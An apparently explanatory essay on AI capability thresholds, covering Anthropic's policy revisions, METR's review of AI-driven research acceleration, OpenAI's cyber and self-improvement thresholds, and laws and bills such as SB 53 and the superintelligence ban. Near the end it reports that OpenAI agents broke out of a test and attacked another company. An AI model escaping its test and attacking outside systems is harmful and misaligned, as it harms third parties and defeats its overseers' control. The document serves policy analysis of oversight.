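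Anthropic's original policy promised the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep and analyze logs of all critical AI development, test its models for dangerous behavior, pursue ambitious security research and publish reports that outsiders review. It recommends that the industry adopt security that could stop the best-resourced governments. It commits to delaying its own work only if it has a clear lead, or if it has yet to make a convincing case for safety and has strong evidence that all its close competitors have done so.

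Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but the change weakens the threshold, which was a promise to stop and is now closer to a promise to report.

### When the estimate lands on the line

Anthropic's earlier policy had a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no threshold for entry-level work.

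Anthropic's February 2026 risk report under the new policy concluded that the risks from automated research were still low. In May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

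By August, Anthropic's estimate of the speedup from AI was almost exactly at the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report put the speedup at less than double. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

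METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

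Doubling the earlier pace may not be enough to cross Anthropic's threshold. The company requires twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI, and also twice the pace it would now expect without that help. Suppose the earlier pace was 1 and AI is responsible for 80% of any increase. At a pace of 2, the increase is 1, of which 0.2 would have happened without AI. The pace without AI would therefore be 1.2, and a pace of 2 is less than twice that, or 2.4.

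| Estimated pace now | Pace expected without AI | Pace needed to cross | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 2.16 | No |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 2.40 | No |
| 2.9 | 1.38 | 2.76 | Yes |

On this reading, Anthropic could have doubled its pace and still be below its threshold. But the policy also counts a doubling that the company *expects*, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

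Outsiders can do little to check either judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold had limited practical effect, however, because crossing it would oblige the company to obtain an external review of any heavily redacted risk report, and METR was already reviewing this one.

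After testing a model more recent than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Acting when a capability can't be ruled out is safer than waiting for proof of it, because whoever wants to proceed must show that the model lacks it. This approach also makes a threshold easier to trigger as tests become less informative, as happened with Anthropic's entry-level threshold.

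### The same ability as a goal

Companies are also trying to develop the ability that their frameworks treat as a danger. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI's internal goals were to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he added that the company might completely fail to meet them. These are better goals than "AGI" because they name a job and a date, and people in the field know roughly what an intern does.

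But OpenAI did not attach a public test to either goal. An "intern" could mean a system that runs an experiment someone else designed, or one that can work on a problem alone for a week. GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, when Brockman spoke of an AGI era. His statement was even harder to check than whether OpenAI had built its intern.

The 2028 goal is also close to OpenAI's own Critical threshold. If the automated researcher is better than the best human researchers, it will reach that threshold, and OpenAI's framework will require the company to have safeguards in place by then or halt development.

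Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" because he considers "AGI" imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work alone on a task for days or weeks, using everything a remote worker could use. Millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

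This is more specific than AGI, but it combines several properties that could arrive years apart. A lab might have one genius long before it has enough chips to run a country of them. The definition of "powerful AI" also doesn't require anyone to act when it arrives. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more useful for prompting action. Amodei seems to regard automated research as the most urgent part. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 he named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down.

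### What the laws count

Lawmakers have not used AGI to decide whom to regulate. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, rely mainly on the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue and the harm a model could do.

| Law | Main test of scope |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations |
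| SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the main duties falling on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| RAISE Act | The same computing and revenue figures |

Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a model by multiplying its parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens of training text, then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but only about an eighth of the American one. The developer can make this estimate before training begins, but can't test the finished model's abilities that early.

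But computing power is a poor guide to ability over time. If training became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, then in about two years a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched by one trained with only 10^25, which would fall outside SB 53. The European law allows for this by letting the European Commission designate models below the law's computing threshold. The underlying standard is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve.

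California's law also defines the catastrophic risks it is meant to prevent as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving specified dangers such as weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. It requires large developers to publish a framework with their own capability thresholds. GovAI notes that all three laws built on company frameworks, and the laws make some of the companies' voluntary practices compulsory.

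Automated research gets less attention in this arrangement than in the companies' own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for AI that improves itself.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

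Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Work could resume only after a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules, and companies would then need a charter from the department. In Europe, the same threshold brings extra duties.

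The bill's threshold for superintelligence is surprisingly low. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is close to an ordinary definition of AGI. If current language models already have general intelligence, as the four professors argue, this definition would probably make them illegal. According to Stan, the bill's own text requires a system to beat people in most domains, which is stricter but leaves the problem of deciding what "most" means. A system would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however narrow its other abilities.

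The bill goes further by banning systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this would cover systems already in use. The sponsors' press release stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, another listed trait. Penalties reach 20 years in prison and apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

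Reason is right that the bill would likely cover existing systems. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI, would be strong evidence of great acceleration. But covering existing systems isn't necessarily a mistake in a bill whose sponsors want to stop advanced AI development now. The harder problem is that the bill gives no figure to separate a programmer's assistant, which accelerates AI research a little, from a fully automated lab, which accelerates it enormously. Anthropic can tolerate an uncertain threshold when the consequence is another review, but an engineer who might go to prison needs to know where the line is.

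Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support the bill. It would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the existing bill mentions once, according to Reason, and never defines.

### Vague wording, rewrites and missing risks

The most obvious objection to capability thresholds is that they can be as vague as AGI. OpenAI's cyber threshold was in dispute even before the company said it couldn't rule out having reached it. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also included the view that the threshold might require a more severe kind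 of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a similar complaint about the term "superhuman research-scientist", since AI is already superhuman at parts of the job.

These disputes are narrower than disputes about AGI and easier to settle with evidence. Wildeford and his opponents could agree on a list of flaws that a model must be able to exploit. METR and Anthropic both arrived at figures just below two, and METR suggested only that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Brockman and Marcus, by contrast, could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it was AGI. Better wording would also help, and companies can put a figure on acceleration, as OpenAI did with its fivefold speedup.

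A harder objection is that a company can rewrite the threshold that binds it. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in March 2025, replaced it in February 2026 and clarified it in April. It revised it again on July 8, and METR thought that models dated a week later might have crossed the early warning threshold. Under the July wording, AI that merely keeps progress steady doesn't meet the threshold. If progress would have fallen by half without AI, and AI restored it to its old pace, the company would not have met the threshold even though AI had doubled the speed of research.

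Anthropic's explanation is reasonable. The threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress, and a steady pace isn't good evidence of that. The company also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and publishes a log of its changes. But as with changes to the definition of AGI, a correction is more convincing when it comes well before the result. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks. This makes it harder for them to change a framework unnoticed, but they can still make changes that suit them.

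A better remedy would be to let third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, as Anthropic itself thinks they eventually should. At present the companies mostly judge themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes that framework's reliance on internal judgment, and *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked danger for which GPT-5.5's safety documentation listed no outside evaluators. METR's work at Anthropic is an improvement, although Anthropic controlled what METR could publish.

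A set of thresholds can also leave out some dangers. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. It has none specifically for cyberattacks, even though the company's Mythos Preview model is very good at finding software flaws. The threshold for automated research is meant to cover fields such as energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

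Companies can add to their lists, and Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year. In the meantime, laws based on computing power offer some protection because they bring a large model under scrutiny whatever it is good at. Waiting for AGI would offer less protection, since a model can be very dangerous in one area while still failing at simple tasks such as counting objects.
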